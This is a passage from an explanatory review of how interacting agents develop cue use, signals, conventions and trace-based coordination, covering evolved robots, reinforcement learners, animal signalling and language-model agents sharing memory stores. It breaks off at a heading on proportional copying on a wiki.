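# How interacting AI agents develop cue response, communication protocols and bargaining

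## Agents, rewards and interaction: the background

In AI research, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions, and receives their consequences. When several agents share an environment, each one is part of the others' surroundings. Over time, the group can develop behaviors that no programmer wrote. The agents may react to each other's movements, use signals with a stable meaning, agree on names, bargain over goods, or all settle on a safe option when a riskier one would have brought a higher reward. Researchers have looked for these behaviors in simulated robots, in programs that learn by trial and error, and more recently in groups of large language models.

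In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) places two simulated robots, each about 7 cm across, in a walled arena one metre square. A dark disc somewhere on the floor counts as food, and the robots can detect it only through their floor sensors when they are on top of it. Each robot can also emit a one-bit signal, a ping with no content, but a partner that receives it can tell its direction and strength. The score is the fraction of a 60-second episode that the robots spend on the food, with no reward for pinging or approaching the partner.

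Three independent runs of the same procedure produced three different pairs of robots. One pair developed a food call, pinging in 96% of the control steps spent on the food and 1.3% of those spent elsewhere. Another pair never pinged, and each robot searched alone. The third pinged almost constantly off the food and somewhat less on it, so the signal worked as a beacon for the partner's position. All three pairs scored between 0.57 and 0.60. To test whether the pings mattered, Montes-Gonzalez replayed 100 test episodes with the signal blocked, and again with the signal arriving from random directions. The silent pair did as well as before. The food-call pair fell from 0.59 to 0.46 without the signal and to 0.35 with random directions. The beacon pair fell from 0.60 to 0.10 without the signal and to 0.20 with random directions. The 0.10 probably overstates how much the beacon pair relied on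 the signal, since a network that has always had a near-constant input may malfunction when that input disappears, but the 0.20 is decent evidence that the receiver was using the direction.

A pattern is emergent when it arises from interaction under general pressures (for the robots, time on food) and nobody programmed or requested it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, define emergence more strictly, as behaviour of a whole system that one cannot deduce from the behaviour of its single components. That definition is hard to apply to a simulation, because everything follows from the code and the random numbers, and what one can deduce depends a good deal on who is deducing. It is easier to check what the designers rewarded and whether the pattern disappears when the interaction is removed. Emergence is also not much of an achievement in itself. *Same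 Method, Different Task* (2026) says it takes little to produce, and gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, in which travelling shapes appear from four rules and no objective.

Some emergent patterns are life-like, meaning that they serve the same function as some animal or human behaviour. The term does not imply experience or intention. The robots' controllers have two numerical inputs named "fear" and "hunger". At each control step, fear shrinks by 0.1%, and hunger grows by 0.5%, or falls if the robot is on the food.

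### The Markov game

The usual mathematical description of such a situation is the Markov game. In the version that Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out, with the discount factor listed separately, it has these parts:

- *N* agents, numbered 1 to *N*.
- A set *S* of states. A state *s* is a full description of the environment at one moment, such as where both robots and the food are.
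- For each agent *i*, a set *Aᵢ* of actions. The actions that all agents take at the same moment make up the joint action *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*_N).
- A transition rule *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that state *s* and joint action *a* lead to state *s′*. For the robots this is the physics simulator.
- For each agent, a reward *rᵢ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), which is a single number.
- For each agent, an observation *oᵢ*, the part of the situation that reaches its sensors.
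- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's policy πᵢ is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns what it has observed so far into probabilities over its actions. The aim is to maximize the expected sum *r*(0) + γ*r*(1) + γ²*r*(2) + …, where *r*(*t*) is the reward at time step *t*. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

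In the robot experiment, each robot's observation is 17 numbers: eight distance readings, three floor readings, four numbers about any ping that has arrived, and one number each for fear and hunger. Its action is two wheel speeds and a choice of whether to ping. Communication needs no separate mechanism, because a ping is an action that doesn't change the physical world but appears in the partner's observation one step later. Neither robot starts with any information about what a ping means.

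### Two learners and a moving target

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents adjust their policies by trial and error to increase their own reward or a shared one. The simplest form is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

One such algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate *Qᵢ*(*o*, *a*) of the total discounted reward that agent *i* can expect if it observes *o* and takes action *a*. At each step every agent takes the action with the highest estimate, or now and then a random one so as to keep exploring. The environment moves on according to *T*. Each agent then receives its own reward and a new observation *o′*, and corrects the estimate it has just relied on:

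*Qᵢ*(*o*, *aᵢ*) ← *Qᵢ*(*o*, *aᵢ*) + α [ *rᵢ* + γ max *Qᵢ*(*o′*, ·) − *Qᵢ*(*o*, *aᵢ*) ]

The bracketed term is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and its old one. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate in each update.

Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. If they choose the same side, they pass and each gets 1. If not, they bump and each gets 0. The encounter then ends, so the γ term drops out. Let α be 0.1, and leave out random exploration. Robot 1 starts with estimates of 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, and robot 2 starts with 0.3 for left and 0.6 for right. Robot 1 therefore goes left and robot 2 goes right. They bump, and the estimates they acted on shrink by a tenth, to 0.45 and 0.54. After two more bumps,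 robot 1's estimate for left is 0.36, below its 0.4 for right, so at the fourth meeting it switches. Robot 2 is still going right, so they pass, and both estimates for right go up. From then on both robots keep right, a convention they reached only because of their starting estimates.

If robot 1 starts at 0.5 for left and 0.4 for right, and robot 2 starts at the reverse, they bump three times, both switch sides at once, and bump again. Each has moved to the side that would have worked if the other had not switched. Without some random exploration to break the symmetry, they would never get past each other.

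This is the moving-target problem, which the technical literature calls non-stationarity. From robot 1's side, the probability of getting from *s* to *s′* after its own action *a*₁ is

*T*₁(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁) = Σ π₂(*a*₂ | *s*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂),

with the sum running over everything robot 2 might do. *T* stays fixed throughout, but π₂ changes whenever robot 2 learns something. The standard proofs that Q-learning finds the best policy assume an environment with fixed rules, and robot 1 does not have one. Papoudakis and colleagues give repeated rock-paper-scissors as an example: if agent 1 leans towards paper, agent 2 learns to play scissors, agent 1 then learns to play rock, and the chase need not end. Many of the remedies in their survey give each learner more information about the others, for instance through a "centralised critic", a component that has access to everybody's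 observations and actions during training and that the agents can do without afterwards. Plain independent learners often do well anyway, but nothing guarantees it.

### Equilibrium and interests

If learning does come to rest, it tends to be at an equilibrium: a combination of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. In symbols, with *Uᵢ* for agent *i*'s expected total reward and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else, *Uᵢ*(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ *Uᵢ*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent and every alternative πᵢ′. The corridor makes a small example. Robot 1's reward comes first in each cell:

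| | Robot 2 keeps left | Robot 2 keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Robot 1 keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both robots keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. In a third equilibrium, each robot picks a side at random with equal odds, for an average reward of 0.5. This equilibrium is unstable, because if one robot favours a side even slightly, the other does better by favouring the same side.

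An equilibrium can be an outcome that every agent likes less than some alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −5. Defecting gives a higher reward whatever the partner does, so in a single round mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation. Repetition changes this because agents can respond to what their partner did in the previous round. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a learning method called LOLA, in which an agent accounts for how its partner's next learning step will change the partner's policy. In experiments, LOLA arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's previous move. The stag hunt presents a different difficulty, because one equilibrium has higher rewards and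 the other is safer.

The same reasoning can explain the silent robots. Pinging and responding are each useless without the other, so no small change helps a pair that does neither. Montes-Gonzalez, following earlier theoretical work by Scott-Phillips and colleagues, offers this as a reason why communication may fail to appear even when it would help. Both robots in a pair carry the same controller, so one mutation changes both, but to help, it would still have to alter pinging and responding together.

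The agents' behavior also depends a good deal on how their rewards relate. Agents share interests when they all get the same reward, as the two robots do. Their interests are opposed when one agent's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in rock-paper-scissors. All other cases are mixed, including the prisoner's dilemma and any ordinary sale, where buyer and seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

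### Three ways behaviour can change

The robots' behaviour changed through selection over 150 generations, not through learning during their lives. Each generation had 48 candidate controllers, each a list of 1,768 numbers. A controller was tested by running it in both robots of a pair for six episodes. The ten best passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 38 places went to offspring that combined the numbers of two parents from the top 25, with random noise added. Other simulations stay closer to biology. In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, an agent's whole strategy is four numbers, the food it eats sets its expected number of offspring, and a mutation replaces one of the four numbers at random.

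Evolving agents by selection lets researchers watch a signal originate. *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication* gives this as the reason for using simulated robots, since nobody can watch the origin of an animal signal. Researchers can also repeat the evolution with one condition changed. When Montes-Gonzalez gave the robots a compass pointing to the food, pinging died out by generation 90 and the score rose to 0.93, so the signal seems to have depended on carrying information that the receiver lacked. The strategies no longer tied in three new runs in a larger arena, where the food call scored 0.55, silence 0.39 and the beacon 0.23. However, the compass result comes from a single run, and three runs per arena are too few to estimate how often a food call evolves. Success in simulation also doesn't establish that any animal took the same path. Because the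 partners shared both a controller and a score, the experiment cannot show whether honest signalling would persist if their interests conflicted.

In reinforcement learning the same agent changes within a training run, as the corridor robots did. The best-known demonstration is from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), where teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable objects. After about 25 million episodes the hiders were using objects to alter the environment in their favour. After another 75 million the seekers were using ramps to climb over obstacles into the hiders' shelter. As many as six distinct strategies appeared, each pushing the other side to find a new one, with no direct reward for touching an object. This is strong evidence that competition alone can produce a sequence of skills, but training that took a hundred million episodes doesn't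 show much about how quickly such skills would arise in nature, or how likely they would be. The results can also be narrow. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication*, note that communication learned through reward tends to break when the task or the mix of agents changes, and that agents from separate training runs may fail to understand each other.

Language-model agents adapt in a third way. A large language model makes their decisions, and usually the model itself stays the same while the text it works from changes. This text includes the conversation so far, notes in a memory and the record of earlier rounds. An agent can therefore pick up a partner's habit within minutes and lose it when the record is removed. *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents* (2026) discusses a 2025 experiment by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in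 which populations of such agents arrived at shared names through repeated interaction, without a central authority imposing them. Agents also converge outside experiments. In an incident that Simon (2026) examines in *The Crowd in the Machine*, some agents independently invented the same mailbox scheme, although shared training or similar instructions could also explain this.

This approach suits questions about how groups of already fluent agents reach agreement, and about what deployed systems will do. It cannot show communication starting from nothing, because the agents arrive with human language and may be repeating what they have read. *Same Method, Different Task* raises another objection. It argues that cooperation, defection and the punishment of cheats only exist where an agent could do better for itself by acting against the group, and that language-model agents have nothing at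 stake. The objection has some merit, because a controller that finds no food leaves no copies and a learner that gets no reward ends up with a different policy, whereas a language model that loses a bargaining game is unchanged. The paper accepts that language models form naming conventions, and its objection is much weaker against experiments on those than against experiments on bargaining or risk. It would presumably also be weaker for agents that developers then trained on the payoffs.

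### Cues, signals, conventions and protocols

Four more terms describe the patterns that pass between agents, whichever route produces them. A cue is a feature or behaviour that others can use as information although it does not exist for that purpose. For example, a robot that circles to stay on the food also shows where the food is to anyone who can see the robot. A signal is a behaviour that exists because of its effect on those who receive it, like the food call. A convention is one of several equally workable ways of doing something, which agents keep up because others follow it, like keeping right in the corridor. A protocol is a shared set of rules for who sends what, when, and how the receiver should respond, such as pinging on the food, staying quiet elsewhere, and steering towards a ping.

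## How cues turn into signals

The distinction between cues and signals comes from biology. In their 2003 book *Animal Signals*, John Maynard Smith and David Harper count an act or a body part as a signal only if it changes how other organisms behave, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receivers' response has also evolved. A cue did not evolve because of its effect on others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of an injured deer whose limp shows a wolf that it will be easy prey. The wolf benefits from noticing the limp, but deer did not evolve to limp because of its effect on wolves.

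Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, separates the cases with two questions, which also pick out a third category, coercion:

| | Did the sender's behaviour evolve to affect the receiver? | Did the receiver's response evolve to react to that behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | yes | yes |
| Cue | no | yes |
| Coercion | yes | no |

A shove is coercion. It makes another animal move, but that animal has no evolved response to shoves.

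Telling a cue from a signal can take some work. Australian crested pigeons make a trilling noise with their wings when they take off, and the rest of the flock often flees. Hingee and Magrath, in *Flights of fear*, found that alarmed take-offs sound different from routine ones, but any bird that flaps harder will make a different noise, so the sound could have been a cue. Murray, Zeil and Magrath, in *Sounds of Modified Flight Feathers Reliably Signal Danger in a Pigeon*, traced a high note in the trill to the eighth flight feather, which is half the width of the others. They trimmed feathers, recorded the birds fleeing, and played the recordings to flocks. The listening pigeons looked up but almost never flew off when the eighth feathers' note was missing, whereas they fled as often as from a normal alarm when only the ninth feathers' note was missing. The researchers wrote in The Conversation,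 in *Those noisy crested pigeons use their unique feathers to sound an alarm*, that no related pigeon has such a narrow feather there. That is the main reason to think that the feather evolved for its noise, and that the noise is a signal.

The definition also applies to agents that learn, because it doesn't require genes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that individual learning and social transmission select among behaviours too. A trained agent's behaviour counts as a signal if training kept it because of its effect on receivers.

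### Why the first signal is hard to get

A signal and a response are each useless without the other, as with the silent robots in Montes-Gonzalez's experiment. *Self-Assembling Games* (Barrett and Skyrms, 2015) makes this problem precise with a small game, a version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced. The world is in state 1 or state 2, and only the sender can observe which. The sender sends signal 1 or signal 2. The receiver observes the signal and takes act 1 or act 2. Both get a payoff of 1 if the act matches the state, and otherwise both get 0.

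Suppose that the two states are equally likely. Let *x* be the probability that the sender sends signal 1 in state 1, minus the probability that it sends signal 1 in state 2. Let *y* be the probability that the receiver takes act 1 after signal 1, minus the probability that it does so after signal 2. So *x* measures how far the sender's behaviour depends on the world, and *y* how far the receiver's behaviour depends on the signal. Each player's expected payoff then works out at

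*U* = ½ + ½ *x y*.

If *x* and *y* are both zero, each player gets ½, and neither can do better by changing alone, because their product stays at zero. This is the silent robots' equilibrium, and the equation suggests two ways out of it. A receiver gains by starting to respond if *x* already differs from zero for some unrelated reason, and a sender gains by starting to signal if *y* does.

The problem is less serious for learners that try things at random, because chance will push *x* and *y* slightly away from zero, and each can then help the other grow. Barrett and Skyrms note that mathematicians have proved that, in some versions of the game, simple reinforcement learners arrive at a working code. The problem is harder for animals that don't interact at all because, as Smit explains, sender and receiver would need complementary mutations at the same time.

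### Ritualization and sensory manipulation

In the first route, which biologists call ritualization, receivers exploit a cue and selection then turns it into a signal. Smit's main example is teeth-baring in dogs. A dog bares its teeth when it is about to bite, and an opponent that notices can flee or threaten back before the bite comes. Once opponents respond this way, a dog can win a contest by baring its teeth without fighting, and selection on both sides turns teeth-baring into a separate threat display. Urine marking may have begun similarly, with animals urinating out of fear when they strayed from the centre of their territory. Visitors would have learned from the urine that an owner was around, and urinating would later have become a way of marking the boundary.

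In sensory manipulation the response comes first, and senders evolve to trigger it. In many insects the male offers the female a prey item and mates while she feeds, which may have begun because females were already attracted to prey. Barrett and Skyrms cite a group of related frog species whose females prefer the same sounds, including low-frequency "chucks". Males of two sister species exploit different preferences from this shared set, which makes sense if the preferences are older than the calls.

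A species of water mite provides a more direct test. The females wait for passing prey with their front legs spread and grab at vibrations in the water. A courting male trembles his legs nearby, and the female often clutches him. The biologist Heather Proctor reasoned that if the males were imitating prey, hungry females should respond more, and they did. Her reconstruction of the mites' family tree was less decisive because it left two equally simple histories. In one, trembling evolved after the hunting posture, as the hypothesis requires. In the other, both appeared together, which neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis.

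Ritualization seems to be the more common route. In the mathematical model that Scott-Phillips and colleagues present in *How do communication systems emerge?* (2012), sensory manipulation requires stricter conditions than ritualization does. Smit gives an intuitive reason. An animal that attends to a cue benefits immediately because the cue predicts something. A female that responds to an imitation of prey may get nothing from it, so selection can remove her response before a signal has formed.

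### The evolved senders that ignored their signal

Most computer models of the honeybee's waggle dance fix the dance in advance and measure how much food the colony collects, according to *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026). Arthur Bernard and three colleagues instead let the code evolve in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*. Displaced communication here means communication about something the receiver is too far away to sense, such as a flower patch far from the hive.

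The simulated agents work in pairs, a sender and a receiver, on a circular track. A nest covers a quarter of the track, and five food sites lie around the rest, only one of which has food in any trial. The sender can detect the food while on the site that has it, but the receiver never can. The sender can also send a signal of any strength from 0 to 1, which the receiver detects only while both are in the nest. Each pair goes through five trials of 100 steps, with the food at a different site each time. Its score depends on how many of the last 20 steps of each trial the receiver spends on the food, and the maximum is 1. A network with five hidden neurons controls each agent. Bernard and colleagues started 40 separate populations of 1,000 pairs with random networks and ran each for 25,000 generations.

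When the signal was switched off, receivers scored about 0.2. Two thirds of them went to the same site in every trial, and the others moved slowly past all five sites, which earns about the same score. When communication was allowed, the average score was 0.47, and 68% of receivers found the food in at least two of the five trials.

The receivers were using the timing of the sender's signal. A sender that finds food near the nest can return early and stay longer, so when the signal starts and how long it lasts both depend on where the food is. Shifting the start of the signal lowered the score in 38 of the 40 populations. Forcing senders to stay in the nest once they entered, which removes the information in the length of stay, lowered it in 21. Both changes lowered the score in 20 populations, and neither had a clear effect in one. Signal strength, the channel that the researchers had built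 for communication, contributed almost nothing. Senders varied it by only 0.005 between trials, and holding it constant barely changed the score, from 0.472 to 0.471.

The order of events fits ritualization. On average, the score first rose clearly above 0.2 only 1.4 generations after senders' timing first varied with the food site. Populations whose senders were late to vary their timing were also late to improve (a correlation of 0.90). So receivers seem to have exploited the timing almost as soon as it carried any information.

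Bernard and colleagues then removed that information by making every sender travel at a fixed speed in a fixed direction. All 40 of these new populations evolved to use signal strength, and they ended with a higher score, 0.51. But they needed about 42 times as many generations to get above 0.2. They stayed at that level for almost 800 generations on average, though the time for individual populations ranged from 20 to 5,000 generations.

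In the equation, a sender that moves about has a non-zero *x* for timing without any signalling, so only the receiver has to change. For signal strength, both *x* and *y* start near zero. Senders have to vary the strength with the food site by chance, and keep doing so until some receiver happens to respond correctly. By then, a population that can use timing already has a working code, which blocks a switch to strength because a receiver that starts to go by strength will misread the timing, and a sender that changes its movements will mislead receivers that rely on them. None of the 40 original populations switched. The researchers think selection prevents a switch because it would temporarily lower the pair's scores. They didn't test this directly, but it is hard to see what else would have kept all 40 populations from switching for so long.

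The comparison between 0.47 and 0.51 is imperfect because the constrained senders also had a predetermined route, so some of their advantage may come from having less to evolve. This makes their slow start more surprising.

There is also reason to think this is an incomplete case of ritualization, because the senders' behaviour had no function of its own before it became a signal. A dog bares its teeth in order to bite, whether or not anyone is watching. The simulated senders were scored only on where the receiver ended up, so they gained nothing from finding food or coming home early. Their travel times varied at first for no particular reason, and as soon as receivers responded, selection preserved the variation for its effect on receivers. The experiment is good evidence that communication develops more easily from by-products of movement than from a purpose-built channel, but it is weaker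 evidence about behaviours that begin with a function of their own.

### Which starting points lead to communication

In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Richard Blythe and Thomas Scott-Phillips varied the starting point. Their agents live on a grid with food at random places, and each has a light it can switch on or off. An agent's strategy has four numbers: *b* sets how readily it uses the light, *c* how closely the light tracks the presence of food, *m* how readily the agent moves, and *d* how strongly its movement tends towards other agents' lights. Communication exists when both *b* × *c* and *m* × *d* are close to 1. Agents can see only the lights of others with the same strategy, which removes any incentive to mislead.

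The researchers ran 500 simulations of 1,000 generations from each starting point:

| Start | *b* | *c* | *m* | *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | communication never emerged |
| Action first (lights on at food, nobody moves) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | communication more likely |
| Reaction first (agents follow lights, nobody uses one) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | communication less likely |

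The action-first start corresponds to ritualization, and the reaction-first start to sensory manipulation. Blythe and Scott-Phillips suspected that ritualization did better because the behaviour it lacked at the start was useful by itself. An agent that starts to move will come across more food even if it never sees a light, whereas an agent that starts to use its light gains nothing until others follow. To test this, they reran the simulations with a bonus for using the light, equal to what agents would have earned by moving. The difference between the two starting points was no longer statistically significant. So ritualization had no built-in advantage in this simulation, and the outcome depended on whether the missing behaviour was useful before communication existed.

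Both of the successful starting points give the agents most of what they need, though. In the action-first case, the agents would already head for lights if they moved at all, so evolution only has to find one number. In the simulations, communication could evolve when one piece was missing but not when all four were, and no runs tested two or three missing pieces. It is also a little puzzling that mobility stayed below 0.1 in the runs that started with no behaviour, since moving helps agents find food.

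In laboratory tasks with the same structure, human participants invented codes without either head start. Blythe and Scott-Phillips attribute this to people's ability to make it obvious that they are trying to communicate, which others can recognize before they know what the message is. They think it quite likely that no other species can do this to the extent required.

### From single signals to a dialogue

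Grouchy, D'Eleuterio and colleagues (2016), in *On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication*, evolved communication in 99 of 100 runs that started with robots that did not communicate. Their simulated robots live on islands and reproduce whenever two of them come close together. A randomly chosen robot dies at each birth, so robots that are slow to find mates tend to die without offspring. Each robot senses its own coordinates, sends a single number to its neighbours and receives one from the nearest, but it can't detect that neighbour's direction or distance. Evolvable equations determine what number it sends and how it moves.

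In the run the paper describes in detail, the robots at first ignored what they received and met only by chance. After about five million time steps, they had begun to send a number that tracked their latitude. This is an indexical signal, one that correlates directly with what it stands for, as a vervet monkey's alarm call does with a type of predator. Two robots that compare numbers can work out which is further north and move towards each other, but they still match longitude only by chance.

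In nine of the 100 runs the robots solved that problem too, over the same one-number channel. The number a robot sends now depends on its latitude, its longitude and the number it is receiving. First the robot with the larger number moves south and the other moves north. As their latitudes converge, both numbers begin to rise, and they rise faster for the robot further west. The larger number also lowers the other robot's number. From then on, a larger number means "west" instead of "north". An observer who saw only one robot's output could not tell which was meant, because the meaning also depends on what the other robot sends. Grouchy and colleagues call this symbolic communication, because the signs get their meaning from their relation to other signs. In other runs the robots developed different codes, such as one with north and south reversed.

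"Symbolic" may be too strong a word for this exchange, which is a feedback loop between two sets of equations and has no vocabulary that the robots could use for anything except meeting. Still, it shows that a code can come to depend on context without a complex brain. How the code came to do so is less clear, because the researchers saved the population only once every 100,000 steps, which they acknowledge is far too seldom to follow the transition. They also point out that animals don't usually know their absolute coordinates, and that humans learn most of their symbols, whereas these robots inherit theirs.

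Their 99 successes in 100 runs seem to conflict with Blythe and Scott-Phillips's result of none in 500. This is probably because the two starting points were "blank" in different ways. Blythe and Scott-Phillips set every behaviour to zero. The mating robots began with random equations and Bernard's foragers with random networks, so some of them presumably happened to send numbers or move in ways that depended on their location. These accidental patterns are cues, and receivers can exploit them if the population has enough of them.

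### Learners that communicate by moving

Reinforcement learners face the same problem. *Learning Translations* (2024) describes one remedy, which is to train the sender and receiver together so that corrections to the receiver also pass back through the channel to the sender. Animals have nothing like this. It may keep large networks from getting stuck as Bernard's populations did, since both sides can change at once. Experiments with the evolved agents can't settle whether it does, because those agents have only a few dozen adjustable numbers each and change by random mutation.

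Some MARL experiments have no message channel. In *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021) trained three pursuers to catch a faster evader. Each pursuer could see where the others were and learned separately. The reward was 50 for a capture and −0.1 for every other step. Pursuers that began training slower than the evader never caught it, so they never got a positive reward to learn from. The researchers therefore started them at 1.2 times the evader's speed, gradually slowed them down, and added examples of pursuers running straight at the evader to early training.

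Pursuers trained in this way could catch the evader while moving at half its speed. A second team was trained the same way, except that its members could not see each other. They learned fixed roles, each always approaching from the same angle, and failed once their speed dropped to 0.8 of the evader's. This comparison is the best evidence that the first team used its members' positions.

Grupen and colleagues also measured how much each pursuer's action *Aᵢ* had to do with a partner's next action *Aⱼ*, using the mutual information

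*I*(*Aᵢ*; *Aⱼ*) = Σ *P*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*) log [ *P*(*aᵢ*, *aⱼ*) / (*P*(*aᵢ*) *P*(*aⱼ*)) ],

which is zero when the two are independent. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the successful team and at most 0.15 for the alternatives. This is weaker evidence, because two pursuers that react to the same evader will have related actions even if they ignore each other. The measure did in fact rise slightly at low speeds for a team that paid no attention to its own members, an effect the researchers call "phantom coordination".

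The paper calls these positions "implicit signals", but by Maynard Smith and Harper's definition they are cues, because a pursuer takes up its position to catch the evader. To show that a position had become a signal, one would have to find pursuers giving up some advantage in the chase to influence a partner. *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging* (2026) also describes a clear case of cue use. Its reinforcement learners can't see food, but they can see which of their neighbours has just found some, a cue the designers supplied. They learn to gather in groups, although they aren't rewarded for grouping.

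Agents have found it harder to learn to signal deliberately through movement. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), agents with jointed bodies had to convey messages through limb motion alone, and successful strategies were difficult to train. The Implicit Channel Protocol, a later method described in *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), avoids this difficulty by treating certain actions as coded messages and copying them into every other agent's next observation. This assumes that every agent sees every action perfectly and immediately, which robots don't. The review *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that communication through actions often performs worse than explicit messages, partly because one action has to serve both the task and the partner,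 a weakness that Bernard's timing code shared.

Language-model agents already respond to words, which any sender can exploit, but they may respond much less to movement. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a trial in which an agent running on a small vision-language model had to work out which of two boxes held a treasure. Another agent turned towards the right box and showed emotion, but the first agent's preferences stayed flat for six time steps. They changed only when the other agent told it where to look. One trial with a small model is weak evidence about the strongest current systems, but it suggests that fluency in language doesn't guarantee the ability to read cues.

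## How agents follow traces left by others

The pursuers in Grupen and colleagues' experiment could react to each other only while they were in view. A trace is a change to the shared environment that other agents can still respond to after the agent that made it has left. Coordination through traces is known as stigmergy. The French entomologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed the idea in 1959, and it offered an answer to the "coordination paradox", in which an insect colony looks well organised although each insect seems to work alone. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) defines stigmergy as a process in which work by one agent leaves a trace that stimulates further work, by the same agent or by others. Agents can then do tasks in the right order without a plan, a controller or direct contact.

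When a trace encourages more of the same behaviour, the result is a feedback loop. The usual example, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also uses, is a trail of ants:

1. An ant that has found food leaves a chemical trail on its way home.
2. Other ants that come across the trail become more likely to take the same route.
3. Those that find the food add to the trail on their way back, which attracts more ants.

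It can be hard to tell which part of a trace insects respond to. Termites build by dropping small pellets, and conditions at the site, such as the shape of a growing pillar, affect where they drop them. According to *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites*, biologists still disagree about the exact stimulus. One candidate is a "cement pheromone" in the building material, but *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features* describes the evidence for it as scarce. Surface curvature predicts where termites build, but moisture evaporates differently from curved surfaces, so the termites could be responding to the curvature or to the evaporation.

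*Modular automatic design of collective behaviors for robots* (Hasselmann and Birattari, 2020) explains that roboticists distinguish stigmergy from direct messages sent by radio, sound or light. For language-model agents, the shared environment is usually text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues as examples.

### Notes in a shared store

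*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use each other's traces without knowing that other agents were there. Four agents shared a store of named entries, which their instructions described as a place for saving intermediate work. Two of the agents each had half of the same calculation. In one run, the first had to add the digits of 659838 to get *C_A*, and the second had to add the digits of 861298 to get *C_B*. Both had to report *C_A* × *C_B*, but neither had the other's number.

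When two agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared a store, both reported the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. With the same instructions but private stores, they never did. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system, and got 47 of 50 with a shared store and 0 of 50 with private ones. This is strong evidence that the agents were using the traces, because only the sharing changed and the logs recorded every read.

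The agents also had to check the store at the right time. Their instructions included the clause "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 of 50 to 1 of 50 in both versions. Every agent with half of the calculation looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, but without the clause none listed its contents again after its partner had written to it. Other models failed at an earlier step. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash saved no halves in 100 runs of the original version, so its agents had nothing to find. When the researchers put the halves in the store beforehand, it succeeded in 50 of 50 runs.

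The agents may not have been writing for each other, in which case their notes were cues and not signals. GPT-6 Astra saved its half in every run, whether the store was shared or private, as one would expect from an agent keeping notes for itself. The agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so the equal rates don't rule out that some hoped another agent would read their notes. But of 381 agents that needed a partner's half and read another agent's entry, only 21 mentioned another party in their recorded reasoning. The task also made the halves easy to find, because it named *C_A* and *C_B* and the agents mostly saved their results under those names.

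### Traces that decay

Entries in that experiment stayed in the store until the run ended, so agents didn't have to renew them. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a store whose contents decayed. The agents remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. Their instructions were to be curious and creative, to "Explore and play!", and to continue their work. They could write to the store and send each other messages, which decayed in the same way.

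After each cycle, the program corrupted letters and digits with a probability that depended on the age *a* of the text, in cycles:

*p*(*a*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(*a* − 10))).

The value of *p* is about 3% at three cycles and 50% at ten. The program deleted the text once *p* passed 95%, at about 16 cycles. If anything lasted longer, an agent must have read it and written it again, or thought of it afresh.

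Jones and Hauert ran ten groups for 100 cycles each, and found three ways of managing the store:

- Four groups kept adding to a few large entries. They rarely left an entry unread, but 38–52% of the characters they read from the store were corrupted.
- Another four wrote new entries each cycle and read them in the next, which kept corruption down to 5–18%.
- The last two used the names of entries as a kind of memory, since names did not decay. One group created 1,690 different names, and often never read what it had stored under them.

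Some invented terms lasted far beyond the 16-cycle limit, and a few proper names lasted for almost the whole run. To reduce the chance of counting reinventions, the researchers looked for terms that appeared at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap of more than ten cycles. They also separated out terms that appeared in more than one group, which the models might simply tend to produce. The terms' persistence is good evidence that the agents renewed some of their traces.

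It is less clear that decay caused them to do so. The study had no comparison group with a permanent store and only a small number of runs, as Jones and Hauert acknowledge. Some similarities between groups have a simpler explanation. For example, all ten groups started naming entries after the cycle number, which was in every agent's prompt.

### Proportional copying on a wiki

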